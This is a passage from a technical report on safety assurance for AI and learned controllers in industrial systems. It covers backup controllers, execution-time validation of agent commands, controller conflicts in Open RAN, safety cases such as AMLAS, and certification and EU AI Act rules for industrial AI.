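The tank is an easy case because closing a valve stops the danger, but some systems have no equivalent command. Phan and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated insulin pump, where the most cautious command is to stop delivering insulin. Blood sugar may still keep falling for some time because of doses already given. The recoverable set therefore has to account for past doses, and the backup controller has to take over before blood sugar looks dangerous.

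A backup controller has to keep the system in a set of safe states, but those states can involve continuous movement and control. Hobbs and colleagues explain that because an aircraft cannot stop in the air, its backup controller can fly it to a safe circle and keep it there, and that a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

A power grid needs this kind of backup. A monitor that disconnected a power station after every suspicious command could push the voltage higher, as the protection devices did in Spain. The monitor's backup controller should keep the station connected and return it to conventional voltage control, with settings that engineers have checked in advance. Albustami and colleagues' filter likewise keeps generators running while it adjusts them.

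Even so, the generators may lack the capacity to meet every limit. To ensure that the optimisation always has an answer, Albustami and colleagues allow it to break the constraint at a price:

*minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + κξ², subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ −ξ*

Here *ξ*, which cannot be negative, is the amount by which the command violates the constraint, and *κ* is the penalty for violating it. The actual filter has one such term for each limit, and its constraints are more complicated because a new set point affects the voltage only through several other devices. When *ξ* is zero, the usual guarantee applies. When it is positive, the filter comes as close to meeting the constraint as the available equipment allows, and operators should receive an alarm.

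Engineers also have to decide which limits the system should break first when it cannot keep them all. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground. On a grid, a brief voltage dip in one region may be preferable to a national blackout, but engineers have to program that priority before an emergency, and the grid needs enough reserve for the software to follow it.

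## Decisions that go out of date or conflict on a shared network

A runtime monitor approves a command based on its latest readings. Even a correctly approved command can do harm, because the readings may go out of date before it takes effect. For example, an operator may stop a machine that must be running for the command to be safe. Another controller may also act on the same equipment, and two commands that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

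### A restart command that arrives after a pause

Suppose an AI agent decides to restart the conveyor at an assembly station. The agent takes about a second to compute the decision, and a supervisor then has to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command that reaches the controller is correctly formed and properly approved, but it could start the belt while someone's hands are in it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure the execution gap and presents a system for catching it.

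Every source of commands, whether a person, a scheduling program or an AI agent, has to attach three things to each command:

- the time of the decision
- how long the decision stays fresh, with an optional deadline for releasing the command
- the conditions it assumes, such as "the line is running" and "the gripper is open"

Software near the controller checks a command's conditions when the command arrives and again just before releasing it. It can check only the conditions it has been given, so when the researchers left out the condition about the line, restart commands got through after every pause. The plant's operator can prevent this by making certain conditions mandatory for each type of command, whatever the source declares.

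Checking a command's age involves two clocks, one where the decision was made and one where the check runs. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds and the clocks may differ by up to 20, the software should accept only commands that appear at most 80 milliseconds old.

### Where the last check runs

The conveyor's controller holds the true state of the line. The checking software has only a copy, which lags slightly behind, so a pause can always occur between the software's last reading of the copy and the start of the belt. Faster software shortens this interval, but only the controller can eliminate it, by checking the state in the same cycle in which it starts the belt.

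The controller can check only that the line is running, or it can check that nothing has changed since the approval, using a version number that goes up whenever the state of the line changes. Suppose the software approves a restart at version 41. An operator then pauses the line (version 42) and sets it running again (version 43). The first check passes because the line is running, but the second fails because the command still carries the number 41. This matters if the operator moved a part or opened a guard during the pause.

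D'Agati and colleagues compared these checks on an emulated controller with a 10-millisecond cycle:

| Last check | Line paused: command took effect during the pause | Line paused and set running again: command took effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the copy only | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Controller checks that the line is running | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Controller checks the version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

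The zeros follow from the design, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment mainly confirms that the version numbers arrived intact and that valid commands still ran. The 567 failures depend on when the researchers injected the pauses, so they do not predict the failure rate in a real plant. The timing of the dangerous pauses is more informative. When the components ran on one server with a small artificial delay, the check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command. Over Wi-Fi, it missed at least half of those that came at 20 to 40 milliseconds, and over a long-distance connection, at least half of those from 160 milliseconds up to 200, the longest delay tested.

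A version number can also be too sensitive. If it goes up whenever anything in the plant changes, an unrelated temperature reading will cancel a valid restart. For regular updates, the chance of this is roughly:

*chance of a false refusal ≈ updates per second × seconds between the two checks*

This formula, or a variant for irregular updates, came within seven percentage points of the measured rates on most of the test systems and within 13 points on small embedded boards. With one version number for the whole plant, the software rejected 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100 updates a second. It rejected none when the version number covered only the values the command relied on.

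Even that was too broad for a condition such as "the pressure is below 250", because the pressure changes constantly without crossing the limit. In a replay of recordings from a hydraulic test rig, the software wrongly refused 37% of such commands. Raising the number only when a condition changes from true to false or back eliminated the false refusals. However, the software must then re-evaluate the conditions affected by every update. With 10,000 conditions on file, it could apply only about 5 to 11 updates a second, so its copy of the plant's state would fall far behind.

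Holding back a stop command because a condition has expired could be dangerous, so D'Agati and colleagues let supervisory stops through without these checks. Each stop also cancels earlier commands to the same machine. Without this cancellation, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop, compared with none when it was used. Emergency stops remain on their own safety-rated circuit and never pass through this software.

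All the controllers in the study were software, with no real motors or sensors attached. The method confirms only that the stated conditions still hold, and the researchers leave physical safety to the plant's protective equipment. Still, checking the conditions where the state is held adds little overhead and removes a race condition that faster computing cannot remove, so it makes sense for any command that could hurt someone.

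### Evidence from several machines

No single controller holds all the facts when machines share a space. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes that another robot enter an aisle whose far end neither can see. One robot may have a recent picture of the aisle, while the other has a radio measurement that would reveal movement. Saruwatari (2026), in *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI*, proposes that the application list in advance the evidence it needs before such a move. The list specifies which claims need support, which sensors count, how old a record may be and how uncertain. A checker then gives one of three answers:

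- **Reject** if any valid record contradicts a required claim, for instance by showing something moving.
- **Accept** if valid records support every required claim and none contradicts one.
- **Abstain** if a required record is missing, expired or otherwise invalid.

The checker looks for contradictions first, so a moving obstacle leads to rejection even if the other evidence has not arrived. Separating rejection from abstention is useful because the robots can respond to an abstention by taking another picture or asking a neighbour for a record, whereas after a rejection they need a new plan.

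Each record also belongs to one proposal. A picture taken to support an earlier route cannot justify the present one, even if both proposals consist of the word "proceed". If a robot has all the records but lacks the authority to decide, it must pass them to the robot that has it, or the system must abstain. A separate safety check on the moving robot can still stop it after the decision.

The rule that an expired record cannot cause a rejection seems questionable. If records last 35 milliseconds, a robot's sighting of a person 40 milliseconds ago cannot cause a rejection, even though people do not leave an aisle that quickly. It would be safer to let evidence of danger last longer than evidence of safety.

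Saruwatari tested the scheme on a computer model with two robots and two required records. Each robot's observation for each record could be missing, invalid, supportive or contradictory. Each claim could be true or false, and the messages in each direction could arrive or not. The program went through all 4⁴ × 2² × 2² = 4,096 possible states. The decision had to come within 33 milliseconds, including 10 for processing. However, the picture was already 20 milliseconds old at the start and expired at 35, so it would expire after 15 milliseconds, well before the deadline. After processing, the robots had only 5 milliseconds to exchange messages.

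The study found that when the first robot has the authority to decide, a reply from the second robot can supply a missing record. This completed the evidence in 64 states, with a combined probability of 8.3%. When the second robot decides, its reply identifies the records it already has, which reduced the average amount of evidence sent from 9.80 to 3.31 kibibytes per proposal. But the extra message takes time and could make the decision late when messages were slow.

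These results are synthetic. Saruwatari chose the probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a robot has a given record, and used no measured radio traffic, real sensors or moving robots. The model ends at the authorised decision, so it does not test physical safety. But it shows that the rules are consistent and that a designer can calculate how much time the evidence leaves for communication.

### Slow proposals from AI agents

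A conventional controller acts a few milliseconds after reading a sensor. An AI agent may take seconds, and its response time varies with the length of its reasoning, the number of tools it uses and how busy the servers are. Its sensor readings become more out of date during that time, and having a second model review the proposed action adds further delay.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measure this delay in control steps:

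*age of an approval in steps = time from reading to action ÷ length of one step, rounded up*

In a loop that acts every quarter of a second, an approval delayed by two seconds is eight steps old. In five simulated computer and network systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given were no longer correct eight steps later.

Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime based on how close the system is to its limit and how fast it has been changing:

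*lifetime = distance to the limit ÷ recent average change per step*

An approval older than its lifetime triggers a fallback action. This rule reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. In the one simulator with performance measurements, the rule did not reduce performance, whereas a fixed age limit for all approvals reduced it noticeably.

The lifetime is an estimate, and it can be too long during a sudden fault. Suppose the steam vessel from the earlier examples is at 7 bar and its pressure has been rising by about 0.02 bar a second. With a limit of 8 bar and one step per second, an approval would last 50 seconds. Then a surge raises the pressure by 0.2 bar a second. The method gives the newest change a weight of only a tenth, so one second later the average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038. The pressure is now 7.2 bar, and the calculated lifetime is 0.8 ÷ 0.038, or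 about 21 seconds, but the vessel will reach the limit in four. The method also sets a maximum lifetime, which would help if it were under four seconds. For a safety limit, engineers should divide the remaining margin by the fastest possible change instead of the recent average.

The main experiment used a fixed rule to approve actions. In a separate test, four language models acted as reviewers in one of the simulators, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those actions may already have been unacceptable when they were approved. Shraga and colleagues have not yet tested language models together with the lifetime rule.

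How often a delay matters depends on when the agent decides. D'Agati and colleagues analysed a workshop's production log to measure how often an idle machine started work while a decision about it was waiting. When decisions were made at random moments during idle periods, the machine started work within a minute in 0.13% of cases and within an hour in 5.4%. When decisions were made as soon as the machine became idle, the figures were 14% and 43%. An agent that responds promptly to events would be closer to these higher figures.

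Engineers should base the time limit for an agent's commands on how fast the plant changes, not on how long the agent usually takes. If conditions change materially every two seconds and the agent needs three, most of its commands will expire, and it is too slow for that control loop. But a limit shorter than the network delay blocks every command, as happened in one of D'Agati and colleagues' tests.

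Agents may also resend a command when no reply arrives. The system from D'Agati and colleagues recognises a repeated command by its identifier and does not release it again. This would not help if the agent replanned and sent the same action under a new identifier, so an instruction such as "set the flow to 40" is safer than "increase the flow by 10".

### Two safe additions that overload a link

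Fresh evidence is not enough when several controllers act at once. Suppose a communication link can carry 100 megabits per second and now carries 70. One controller wants to add 20 for video traffic, and another wants to add 20 for a software update. Each checks its addition against the 30 to spare:

*70 + 20 = 90, which is less than 100*

Both checks pass, both controllers act, and the load becomes 110. Both controllers worked correctly, and the reading they used may have been only a millisecond old.

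The link now receives 10 megabits more each second than it can send. If the equipment stores the excess, the queue reaches 300 megabits after 30 seconds, and a new message waits three seconds. That message could be a command to close the steam vessel's valve, even though neither controller helps operate the vessel. The Iberian blackout was a far larger case in which locally triggered actions affected the whole system.

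A version number can prevent the overload if a single device controls the link and handles requests one at a time. The first addition changes the load and raises the version number, so the device rejects the second request, which still carries the old number. The second controller then has to check again, and finds only 10 to spare. This is harder to arrange when the controllers affect the same thing through different equipment, as they often do in a mobile network.

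### Conflicts between radio applications

In an O-RAN mobile network, the faster controller runs several applications at once, often from different companies. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, reviewed 106 papers on conflicts in automated radio networks, which fall into three types:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications set the same parameter to different values | To relieve a crowded cell, one application changes the setting that decides when phones move to a neighbouring cell; another changes it back because phones are moving too early |
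| Indirect | Two applications set different parameters that are known to affect the same thing | One tilts an antenna while another changes the handover setting, and both shift the boundary between cells |
| Implicit | One application harms another's results through a link that nobody had recorded | One switches off part of a cell's capacity to save energy; another sees data speeds fall and has no information about the cause |

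In a direct conflict between two applications, the later command replaces the earlier one, and the application that sent the earlier command is not notified. It detects that its change had no effect and tries again in the next cycle, so the two applications can keep overriding each other indefinitely. Two applications can share a parameter without conflict if their acceptable ranges overlap. For example, if one works with any value from 2 to 6 and the other with any value from 4 to 8, a value of 5 works for both.

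Applications on different timescales can also conflict. The slower controller may set a policy for the next few minutes, and an application on the faster controller can contradict it within a second. According to Wadud and colleagues, O-RAN does not yet specify how to resolve conflicts between separate controllers that manage neighbouring areas.

A network operator can check for conflicts before installing an application. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a tool for this, PACIFISTA, which runs applications in an isolated test environment and measures how severely they would interfere. During operation, the controller needs a record of what each application affects. The design in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) keeps a database of which application sets each parameter, which measurements each parameter affects,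 and what changed recently. The controller can then detect a direct conflict by comparing requests. It can detect an implicit conflict only when performance drops, because the database has no entry for the link that caused the conflict.

Researchers have tried many ways to resolve conflicts after detecting them. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) cites the last result below, and the others come from Wadud and colleagues' review.

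| Method | Reported result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, with more weight for some applications | Up to 7.7% better than equal weights | Artificial example with two applications |
| The same | 2% gain | Simulated network in Hamburg |
| Energy-saving application that decides when to override objections from others | Correct decisions rose from 58.3% to 72.9% | Synthetic scenarios |
| Learned program that accepts, rejects or adjusts requests | Lowest penalty score at medium and high load | Simulation of one indirect conflict |
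| Learned allocation of radio resources | 19% more data carried | Not stated in the summary |

The gains are mostly modest, and the figures are not comparable because each study used its own measure and baseline. The figures also describe average performance, so a method could let a network carry 19% more data overall and still delay a message that a substation needs. Wadud and colleagues found no common benchmark and little work on checking whether a method has actually resolved a conflict.

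Bargaining is also weak because it relies on what each application reports about its own needs. An application could exaggerate them to get a better result, and none of the conflict-management studies in the review used a method that gives applications an incentive to report truthfully. This matters when competitors share a network, but hardly at all when one company writes all the applications.

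### Dependency-aware assurance

Belter and Głąbowski propose a layer between the controllers and the network that records what each decision depends on and withdraws its approval when those things change. Their model describes a controller as *(G, S, A, D, P)* and each of its decisions as *(a, α, δ)*:

| Symbol | Meaning | For the video controller on the link |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | Objective | Carry more video |
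| *S* | State it observes | Load of 70 |
| *A* | Actions it can take | Add or remove traffic |
| *D* | Resources, constraints and other controllers it depends on | The link and the software-update controller |
| *P* | Priority | Lower than that of substation commands |
| *a* | The chosen action | Add 20 |
| *α* | Assumptions behind this decision | Load is at most 80 |
| *δ* | Dependencies of this decision | The link still has a capacity of 100 |

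A decision *d* is valid at time *t* if the network's state satisfies its assumptions and its dependencies have not changed by more than an acceptable amount:

*Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ*

The video controller's decision assumes that the load is 70. Once the software update raises the load to 90, the decision is no longer valid and the layer withdraws its approval, even though the controller's reasoning was sound.

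This rule alone would not have prevented the overload, because both decisions are valid at a load of 70. In the model, the layer therefore also checks whether two controllers' actions conflict when *D* for one overlaps with *D* for the other. It also has to count additions it has approved that have not yet reached the link, or the original race will recur inside the layer.

When it finds a conflict, the layer has five possible responses:

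| Response | On the link |
|---|---|
| Accept | The software update adds its 20 |
| Modify | The video controller may add only 10 |
| Delay | The video controller waits until the load falls to 80 |
| Reject | The video controller may add nothing |
| Roll back | The layer removes video traffic it had already allowed, because a more important service needs the room |

The choice depends on the controllers' priorities, the harm at stake, how easily the action can be reversed and the time available. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, an energy-saving controller tries to switch off a radio carrier just as another controller predicts more traffic. The layer reduces the carrier's power instead, which saves some energy and keeps the carrier available.

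The layer's checks must fit within each loop's time budget, which gets harder as the number of controllers grows. Comparing every pair among *N* controllers requires *N(N − 1) ÷ 2* comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 controllers. The proposal reduces this number by comparing only controllers that share a dependency, and it moves slower analysis out of the critical path. But comparing pairs can miss a problem that arises only when three controllers act together. If three controllers each add 12 to the link, any two bring the load to 94, while all three bring it to 106. The layer should therefore add up all the requests for a shared capacity.

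If time runs out before the conflict is resolved, the layer rejects the lower-priority action and lets the higher-priority one proceed. That action may be unsafe for other reasons, so the layer should still check it against the fixed limits.

The hardest part is identifying the assumptions behind a learned controller's decisions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining the operator's own rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, explanations extracted from the model, and experience of when similar decisions worked. Where these leave gaps, the layer would treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. On a busy network that could block much useful work, just as using a plant-wide version number blocked 64% of valid commands.

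The paper reports no experiments, so the proposal's speed and rate of false refusals are unknown. For now, the proposal is most useful as a list of what a network operator would have to write down.

### Limits that each controller keeps for itself

Controllers can also avoid conflicts without communicating, if each stays within a limit that leaves room for the others. On the link, the operator could divide the 30 megabits of spare capacity in advance and give each controller 15. The load then cannot exceed 70 + 15 + 15 = 100 megabits, whatever the controllers decide and whenever they act.

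*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* applies this idea to physical safety. Each agent has its own advanced controller, backup controller and switch, as in the ordinary Simplex design. The paper proves that the whole group is safe if every agent follows its own local rules. Its case studies are a flock of moving agents that must not collide, ground rovers that travel between waypoints, and a microgrid (a small local power network).

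*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts between control-system parts that may run at different speeds. Each part guarantees something about its own behaviour, provided that the others keep their guarantees. For example, a video controller might guarantee to add no more than 15 units of traffic if the other traffic stays at or below 85. Runtime monitors enforce the contracts, so the parts can use uncertified controllers.

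Local limits waste capacity, because the video controller is not allowed to add 20 even when the software update needs nothing. They also depend on conditions outside the controllers' control, so two allowances of 15 are no longer safe if ordinary traffic on the link grows from 70 to 80. A new controller cannot join until someone has divided the capacity again and shown that the new limits are safe together.

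### Central arbitration, reservations and local limits compared

With central arbitration, every controller sends its request to one program, which decides. With reservations, a controller must claim capacity from the device that owns it before acting. A lock is the strictest kind of reservation, because it lets only one controller change a device at a time.

| Method | Delay before acting | Conflicts it covers | Main weaknesses |
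|---|---|---|---|
| Central arbitration | A message each way, plus the time to compare requests | Direct conflicts, and indirect ones it has on record, among all controllers that report to it | Slow over long distances; if it fails, every controller has to fall back on something else |
| Locks or reservations | A message each way to the device's owner, plus any wait for another controller to finish | Competing claims on something countable or on one device | Controllers may hold capacity they do not use, or wait for each other forever |
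| Local limits | None beyond the controller's own check | Whatever the proof of the limits includes | Wasted capacity; new limits when conditions or controllers change |

Arbiters, reservations and proofs do not reliably cover implicit conflicts, because each would need to include a connection that nobody has identified. An operator still has to watch for unexplained drops in performance and be able to undo recent changes.

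A controller that crashes while holding a reservation could block a device indefinitely, so reservations usually expire. But if a controller reserves a valve for one second and its command takes a second and a half to cross an unreliable network, another controller may have reserved the valve by then, and the late command would disrupt the second controller's work. To prevent this, the owner usually numbers reservations in increasing order, and the valve refuses any command with a lower number than the highest it has received. Controllers that need the same two devices can also block each other if each holds one and waits for the other. Requiring all controllers to reserve devices in the same order prevents this.

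For a network that carries commands to physical equipment, local limits are the best basis for fast decisions because they keep working when messages are late or lost. A central program can recover some of the wasted capacity by adjusting the limits every few seconds. To move 5 megabits of allowance from the video controller to the software update, it must first lower the video limit to 10, wait for confirmation that the video controller has applied the change, and only then raise the other limit to 20. If it raised that limit first and the message to the video controller got lost, the two controllers could together add 35 megabits to a link with room for 30.

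## Safety cases, certification and the law

An owner who has used the methods described so far has a failure-rate target, some proofs, months of test records and a monitor that overrides dangerous commands. None of these is enough alone, so a safety case combines them into one argument. It starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each.

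### A safety case for the water tank

In the earlier example of runtime assurance, a learned controller fills a tank that overflows at 10 m, and a monitor closes the inlet valve if the level reaches 9.725 m. Suppose the owner will tolerate one overflow in 100 years, or 0.01 a year:

*overflows per year = overrides needed per year × chance that an override fails*

In the first year, the tank needed four overrides. That may have been a lucky year, but at 95% confidence the true average is below about 9.2 a year, which the engineers round up to ten. They also trigger the protection on purpose 3,000 times without a failure, which at the same confidence puts its chance of failing below 1 in 1,000. Ten times 1 in 1,000 is 0.01, so the tank appears to meet the target. The argument rests on five claims:

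| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tank needs at most ten overrides a year | A year's log with four overrides | Later years will be like the first | The first year had no flood or burst main to disturb the controller |
| 2. An override at 9.725 m keeps the water from passing 10 m | The calculation of the threshold | The level rises by at most 0.05 m a second, and the command arrives within half a second | Someone may add a pump, or other traffic may delay the command |
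| 3. The monitor, its sensor and the valve fail in at most 1 of 1,000 demands | 3,000 test demands without a failure | The tests were like real demands | A valve that closes every few minutes in a test has no time to stick, as it might after a month standing open |
| 4. No single fault both causes the need for an override and defeats it | Wiring diagrams, and tests with deliberately broken parts | The diagrams match the site | Both sensors may share a power supply |
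| 5. Closing the valve harms nobody | The hazard analysis | The analysts knew everything the tank supplies | The tank may feed a fire main, which would run dry |

With runtime assurance, the learned controller appears only in the first row, but the safety case then depends heavily on the fourth claim. If one override in 20 came from a fault that also disabled the protection, the tank would overflow 0.5 times a year, 50 times the tolerable rate.

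Engineers can search for such faults with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) cites a proposal to combine fault trees with hazard analysis in safety cases for automated factories. For the tank, a fault tree would show that two branches everyone had thought were separate depend on the same power supply.

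Confidence that all the claims hold also falls as claims are added. The first and third claims each hold with 95% confidence, so the engineers can be sure of only 90% confidence in both together. Raising that to 95% could be done by aiming for 97.5% on each, but this would take about 3,700 test demands instead of 3,000, and four overrides in a year would no longer quite support a limit of ten. The fifth claim has no percentage because it depends on whether somebody remembered the fire main.

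### AMLAS, a method for learned components

Sometimes a monitor cannot carry the argument. If a camera and a neural network watch for people beside a factory press, there may be no simpler device that can tell when the network has missed someone, so the safety case has to cover the network itself. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for doing this, developed at the University of York. It consists of reusable patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence while developers build the model. The process has six stages, shown here with an invented example:

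| Stage | For the camera beside the press |
|---|---|
| Scope | The network must notice anyone within 2 m of the press, in the lighting of this hall |
| Safety requirements | It may miss at most one approach in 10,000, including people who are crouching or partly hidden |
| Data | The pictures cover the clothes, postures and light levels found in the hall, and their labels are accurate |
| Training | The developers record why they chose this network and how they tested it along the way |
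| Verification | Testers use pictures that the developers never had |
| Deployment | The network still works on the real camera and computer, and the system detects a dirty lens |

Like TR 5469, the method traces hazards through to requirements for data. Developers must also write down why the data are good enough. This is a lot of work for one component: *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a system that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. Some evidence also requires extensive testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the press camera meets its requirement would take about 30,000 varied approaches without a miss.

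The safety argument for the component also has to fit into the argument for the whole system. Even the best possible network cannot protect a person who can reach the press in one second if the press takes two seconds to stop.

### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. The company has built the plant, the opening date is near, and the document is meant to argue for that conclusion. Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, have argued that this invites confirmation bias, where writers look for evidence in favour and overlook the rest. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

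Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias exists with or without one, and that a written argument lets reviewers see it. A reviewer can point to the third claim about the tank and ask how long the valve stood open between tests, but can do little with a ticked box marked "valve tested". Writers can also list the reasons why each claim might be false and rule them out or admit that they remain, as in the last column of the tank's table.

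The reply is convincing only if the person who fills in that column has no stake in the answer and can refuse approval. An engineer who has just spent two weeks triggering a valve 3,000 times is unlikely to object that the tests were unrealistic.

### Who certifies what

In certification, an outsider assesses at least part of the safety argument. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Certifiers rely on standards for guidance on how developers can show compliance. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

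Certificates look much alike, but they can cover very different things:

| Subject of the certificate | What the certifier checks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A component | A device, such as a sensor or safety controller, meets a standard | Whether the site chose the right device and connected it properly |
| A complete system | The parts together perform a safety function under stated conditions | Whether those conditions hold on the site |
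| A development process | The company's way of specifying, building and testing is sound | Whether a particular product is safe |
| An organisation | Staff, responsibilities and records at a named site support that process | The same, and what happens at other sites |

The German automation company Pilz holds separate certificates for a product and for its management system. In April, TÜV SÜD (2026) certified one of its safety controllers under the EU's Machinery Regulation for five years, and the certificate applies only to the product that Pilz presented for testing. In July, TÜV SÜD (2026) certified Pilz's management system for developing and producing safety equipment up to SIL 3. From the second certificate alone, a buyer would know that Pilz works carefully, but not whether any particular controller had been certified. TÜV Rheinland (2024) states that its similar certificate for the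 engineering firm embeX covers one company location and does not replace the certification of specific safety systems.

Certificates for complete systems come with conditions. One from TÜV Italia, for a system of safety sensors and their controller, requires the user to follow the manufacturer's instructions on where to mount the sensors and how to set up and validate them. The same certificate lists about five dangerous failures per billion hours for one function. That rate alone would fit SIL 4, but the system is rated SIL 2. A SIL also depends on the structure of the design and the precautions taken against design mistakes.

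### Certificates for AI in industrial safety

At least one certified safety device uses a neural network to make its decisions. The FL4000H detects fires in places such as fuel depots. According to MSA Safety's *FL4000H Multi-spectrum IR Flame Detector*, a neural network distinguishes real flames from most sources of false alarms. The product brochure from MSA Safety (2024) shows that the network classifies readings from infrared sensors and the result goes to the alarm outputs. The brochure describes the detector as "SIL 3 Suitable" and certified to IEC 61508 by the testing organisation FM.

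"Suitable" means only that the detector can form part of a SIL 3 safety function, and the rest of the function still needs its own assessment. The published failure figures apply only to the detector's analogue output, in a function that the plant seldom needs, with a test every 90 days. They appear to count hardware failures, so they do not measure how often the network mistakes a fire for a hot engine. Because the network sits between the sensors and the alarm, such a mistake could suppress a real alarm. This arrangement is riskier than the one recommended earlier, in which a learned detector can trigger the safe action but never block it.

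The Czech company Invanta makes NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that watches the area around presses, crushers and robots and stops the machine when someone enters a danger zone. Brno Region describes it as a camera combined with a small computer running a neural network. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that NeuraSafe had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands, so a dangerous press would normally need other protection as well. Invanta calls NeuraSafe the first certified camera sensor of its kind, but does not name the certifier.

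TÜV Rheinland (2026) has completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The certification covers the management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, but does not cover any vehicle or model. The specification calls for evidence about data sets, training and behaviour in operation, as well as about software, which makes it a plausible pattern for industry to follow.

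None of these certificates covers a learned controller that runs a process. The two industrial devices detect a hazard, and the response to it is simple. Invanta and TÜV Rheinland did not publish how long the assessment took, so the usual range for safety systems, months to years, is still the best guide.

Certifiers are trying to make the work quicker and more uniform. 财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture are using NVIDIA technology to speed up independent certification of industrial automation, which might let new production plants start up 30% sooner. That is a hoped-for gain for whole plants, so it does not show how much faster an assessor could approve a neural network. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) has published an audit catalogue for machine learning, with risk-based minimum requirements and statistical tests on independent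 data. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) concede in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, the paper behind the catalogue, that practical schemes for certifying AI in safety-critical uses are still scarce. Several of these researchers work for TÜV AUSTRIA, which has a commercial interest in filling that gap.

### What government agencies advise

In the meantime, owners can turn to the joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with partner agencies in December 2025. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is in the loop. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poor a model's results may become before the plant stops using it. The agencies' firmest advice is that language models, which can invent plausible but false information, "almost certainly should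 not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

The agencies' advice on active control addresses safety and the risk that an AI system will be too slow for the strict timing of a control loop. Adding a person increases the delay. Conventional automation is the only realistic fallback for anything as fast as the Iberian cascade, though manual control may be enough for a tank that takes minutes to fill. The agencies recognise that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using a safety threshold or a different kind of sensor to call in an operator, who then at least has a reason to check the system.

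The agencies also found that international standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. The three documents they recommend, all from ETSI, cover AI security, such as how to protect a model from tampering, but not how to show that the model will close a valve in time. TS 22440 should provide some of the missing guidance when it is finished.

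The guidance is not legally binding, but an owner can make some of it binding by contract. The agencies recommend that owners require suppliers to disclose the AI inside their products, report any sign that the AI can act wrongly, and let the owner switch AI features off. Without that disclosure, an owner could write a safety case for a conventional controller without realising that the device contains a learned one.

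### The EU AI Act after the changes of July 2026

The AI Act of 2024 sets binding requirements for AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, covering such matters as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those requirements and changed what they apply to. An industrial system can now come under them, or under equivalent rules, in three ways:

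| Type of system | Example | Law that sets the AI requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | A model that detects dangerous pressure in a gas network | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product other than machinery, if the product needs outside assessment for health and safety | A model in the safety system of a lift or a pressure vessel | AI Act, alongside the law on that product | 2 August 2028 |
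| Safety component of machinery, under the same condition | A camera that stops a press | Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |

Critical infrastructure here means road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical plants, regardless of how dangerous their contents are. The learned controller at Yokogawa's butadiene plant would therefore come under the high-risk rules only if it counted as a safety component of a regulated product.

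The definition of "safety component" therefore matters a great deal. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this a narrower test, though the amendment narrows only the purpose criterion and keeps the failure criterion.

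Suppose the steam vessel from the earlier examples belongs to a district heating network. Its learned controller is meant to save energy, which suggests an exemption. But the controller also raised the number of dangerous demands from 0.1 to 1 a year, so its failure could clearly hurt someone. The manufacturer could argue that the separate safety function and the relief valve would catch any such failure. The amended text does not settle whether to judge the controller with or without those protections.

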